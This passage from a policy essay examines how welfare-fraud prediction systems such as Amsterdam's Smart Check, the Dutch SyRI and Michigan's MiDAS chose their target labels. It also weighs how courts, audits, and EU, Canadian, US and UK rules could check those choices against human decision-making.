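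The Participation Council could only advise, and the city dissolved it in 2024. The rules for its successor, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), reserve at least six of up to twelve seats for clients or their organisations, but it too can only advise. A stronger arrangement would let such a council delay a pilot until elected officials had answered its objections in public. This would give recipients some power without letting one committee decide the city's welfare policy.

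Auditors may not be able to examine the label even when an agency cooperates. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving reporters the applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests for city staff to run and received only totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as probably the first arrangement of its kind. The arrangement let the reporters trace the bias through each version of the model, although the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. But group totals don't show whether an investigator was right to label a particular application investigation-worthy. To check that, an auditor would need to read a sample of files under a confidentiality agreement.

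Many audits would not look for a bad target. O'Sullivan (2026) argues in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that most current audits concentrate on balancing error rates between groups, and that a system can pass while serving a punitive policy. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which examines five years of decisions at a public employment service, reports that independent audits of systems in use are also uncommon.

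Courts have the strongest powers, but they rule on whether a system is lawful, which may have little to do with its target. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that the legislation behind the system did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy. Using less personal data might have changed that ruling even if the label had been worse, while a better label alone might not have.

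A Michigan case shows that judges can recognise a bad target and still provide no remedy. According to Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, the state's MiDAS system accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud over two years without human involvement. An audit found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. The system did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes. In 2023 a federal appeals court agreed that it made no sense to let a program make findings that depend on a person's intent. But the court treated this as a failure of policy and dismissed the claims against state officials because the officials had not violated a clearly established constitutional right. The few remaining plaintiffs received $180,000 in total from two contractors. People in other class actions waited almost a decade for compensation.

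Individual hearings are even less likely to expose a bad target. Gilman cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argues that a hearing officer is unlikely to notice that designers chose the wrong outcome variable, and could not correct it for everyone. Many people never reach a hearing, including the roughly 45 percent of Americans accused of food stamp fraud who waive theirs. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban reply that people should have a right to contest decisions because it protects their dignity. Gilman agrees that hearings are essential but also wants the law to require testing before deployment.

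### What the law requires before deployment

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. The Act requires developers to design such a system so that a person can disregard its output or stop it. Before first using one, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment covers who the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain.

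These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act's rules on data and documentation come closest to covering the choice of target. Article 10 requires developers to consider what their data is supposed to measure, and the technical documentation must explain what the system is designed to optimise. Meeting these requirements carefully for Smart Check would have revealed the difference between preventing debts and predicting which applications investigators found suspicious. But developers of benefit systems generally assess their own compliance, and the agency's rights assessment does not have to compare alternative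 labels, so a public body could complete every form and still use a poor proxy.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before they put a system into use. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. From the second level up, outside experts or other qualified reviewers must examine the system, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. Departments must also test their data for bias and check that it is relevant and accurate. A reviewer could use these duties to question the label, but the directive does not require a separate test of whether the label matches the programme's goal. The directive also does not bind the provinces, which run most social assistance.

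In the United States, two federal memoranda cover how agencies use and buy AI. PA Times reports that agencies must appoint chief AI officers, set up governance boards and manage the risks of high-impact systems. Federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact. The memorandum on use, M-25-21, requires agencies to test a high-impact system before deployment and write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and whether the data is appropriate. Someone who did not develop the system must review it. These requirements give a reviewer good grounds to challenge a label, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

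The memoranda bind federal agencies, but states run much of the benefits system, including unemployment insurance and the daily administration of food assistance and Medicaid. Gilman finds no general requirement to build due process or quality standards into such systems at the design stage. Howe argues in *New Technologies, Old Rights* that this lack of direct regulation threatens people's access to benefits, though lawsuits can still help.

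Britain relies mainly on general duties. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must consider how their policies affect people with characteristics such as age, disability and race. Data protection law requires an impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk. If a significant decision is fully automated, the person affected must be able to contest it and have a human intervene. Central government departments must also publish records of many of their algorithmic tools.

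A reviewer could use the equality duty to challenge a label that disadvantages older people, but the duty would not help if the label were equally wrong for everyone. Publishing information about a model may not reveal its label either, since the public record for the Universal Credit advances model describes the label only vaguely. Amsterdam's register entry was last updated two years after the pilot ended, but it still lists the model's expected advantages over caseworkers and omits the pilot's results.

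All four sets of rules let reviewers examine the target, but none requires an agency to show that its label is better than the available alternatives. A short addition could fix this by requiring that, before deployment, the agency publish the intended target, the recorded outcome and a comparison of the two on a random sample, and that an official outside the development team approve them.

### The case against predictive optimisation

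Some researchers think such reviews start from the wrong assumption. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that agencies should consider any system that uses *predictive optimisation* illegitimate unless its developer can justify it. They define the term as using machine learning to predict future outcomes about individuals and making decisions based on those predictions. This includes tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but not fixed points tables.

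"Against Predictive Optimization" reviews 387 reports, articles and other sources, examines eight prominent systems closely, and identifies seven recurring flaws. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. The recorded outcome may not match what decision-makers care about. The people in the training data may differ from those the agency will score. Many social outcomes are hard to predict at all. The model may work worse for some groups, people may have no meaningful way to contest its results, and they may change their behaviour to improve their scores.

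Developers can often fix one of these flaws, but the fix may make another worse. Suppose a child welfare agency stops predicting foster care placements, because they depend on its own decisions, and instead predicts serious injuries that hospitals record. These injuries are a closer measure of harm, but they are much rarer and so harder to predict. The new label also misses neglect and injuries that are never taken to a hospital. The agency could add school records to cover neglect, but teachers may report some families more readily than others. Wang and colleagues conclude that redesigning a system does not easily remove the flaws, and that these flaws undermine developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

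Wang, Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to shift the burden of proof from critics to developers. Usually an agency adopts a system and critics have to show that it does harm, often without access to the data. Under their proposal, the developer would have to explain how the system avoids all seven flaws before anyone used it. Their paper includes 27 questions that developers and critics can use for this. Their draft described predictive optimisation as presumptively illegitimate, but in the journal version (2024) they instead claim that its problems "cause it to fail on its own terms".

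The hospital spending model is evidence against the broadest form of this argument, because using a better label removed most of the measured bias. The argument is stronger for fraud, where investigators must still decide which claimants meant to deceive, even when cases are chosen at random.

Smart Check is a borderline case, since it looked for problems in applications that people had already submitted instead of predicting their future behaviour. But Groot Wassink effectively put the burden of proof on the developers. He ended the project because they could not show that the model was free of discrimination.

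### Unaided decisions also need a justification

When Amsterdam dropped the model, it returned to a process that its own tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that many of de Zwart's criticisms also apply to the caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

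Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an agency would do without a model. Sometimes the model appears to be better than that alternative. After New Jersey introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, the number of people in pretrial detention fell by 67 percent, although other reforms make it hard to tell how much the scores contributed. Firmer evidence comes from a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where advice guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Treating every such system as illegitimate by default could delay benefits like these.

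The Georgia State trial is convincing because it measured whether more students graduated, not whether a model predicted its label accurately. Developers who say their system is better than human judgement should have to provide this kind of evidence. Pointing to human mistakes is not enough, because a model trained on human decisions may copy those mistakes and apply them to everyone. Smart Check, for example, scored every application in the pilot, whereas a biased caseworker affects only the people on their caseload.

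The agency should also have to justify its existing process. Amsterdam could draw a random sample of applications and have experienced staff judge each one without knowing whether a caseworker or the model had flagged it. If the model did better, the city would have a reason to continue with it. If both did badly, the city would need to retrain its caseworkers or change the rules they apply, as well as cancelling the model.

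An agency may also have better options than either a model or its current process. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the rising cost of living and the requirement to document every change that might affect a person's benefits. Gilman recommends simpler rules and clearer forms, and cites research showing that simplification does not increase fraud. With simpler rules and forms, fewer applicants would make the honest mistakes that both Smart Check and the caseworkers were looking for.
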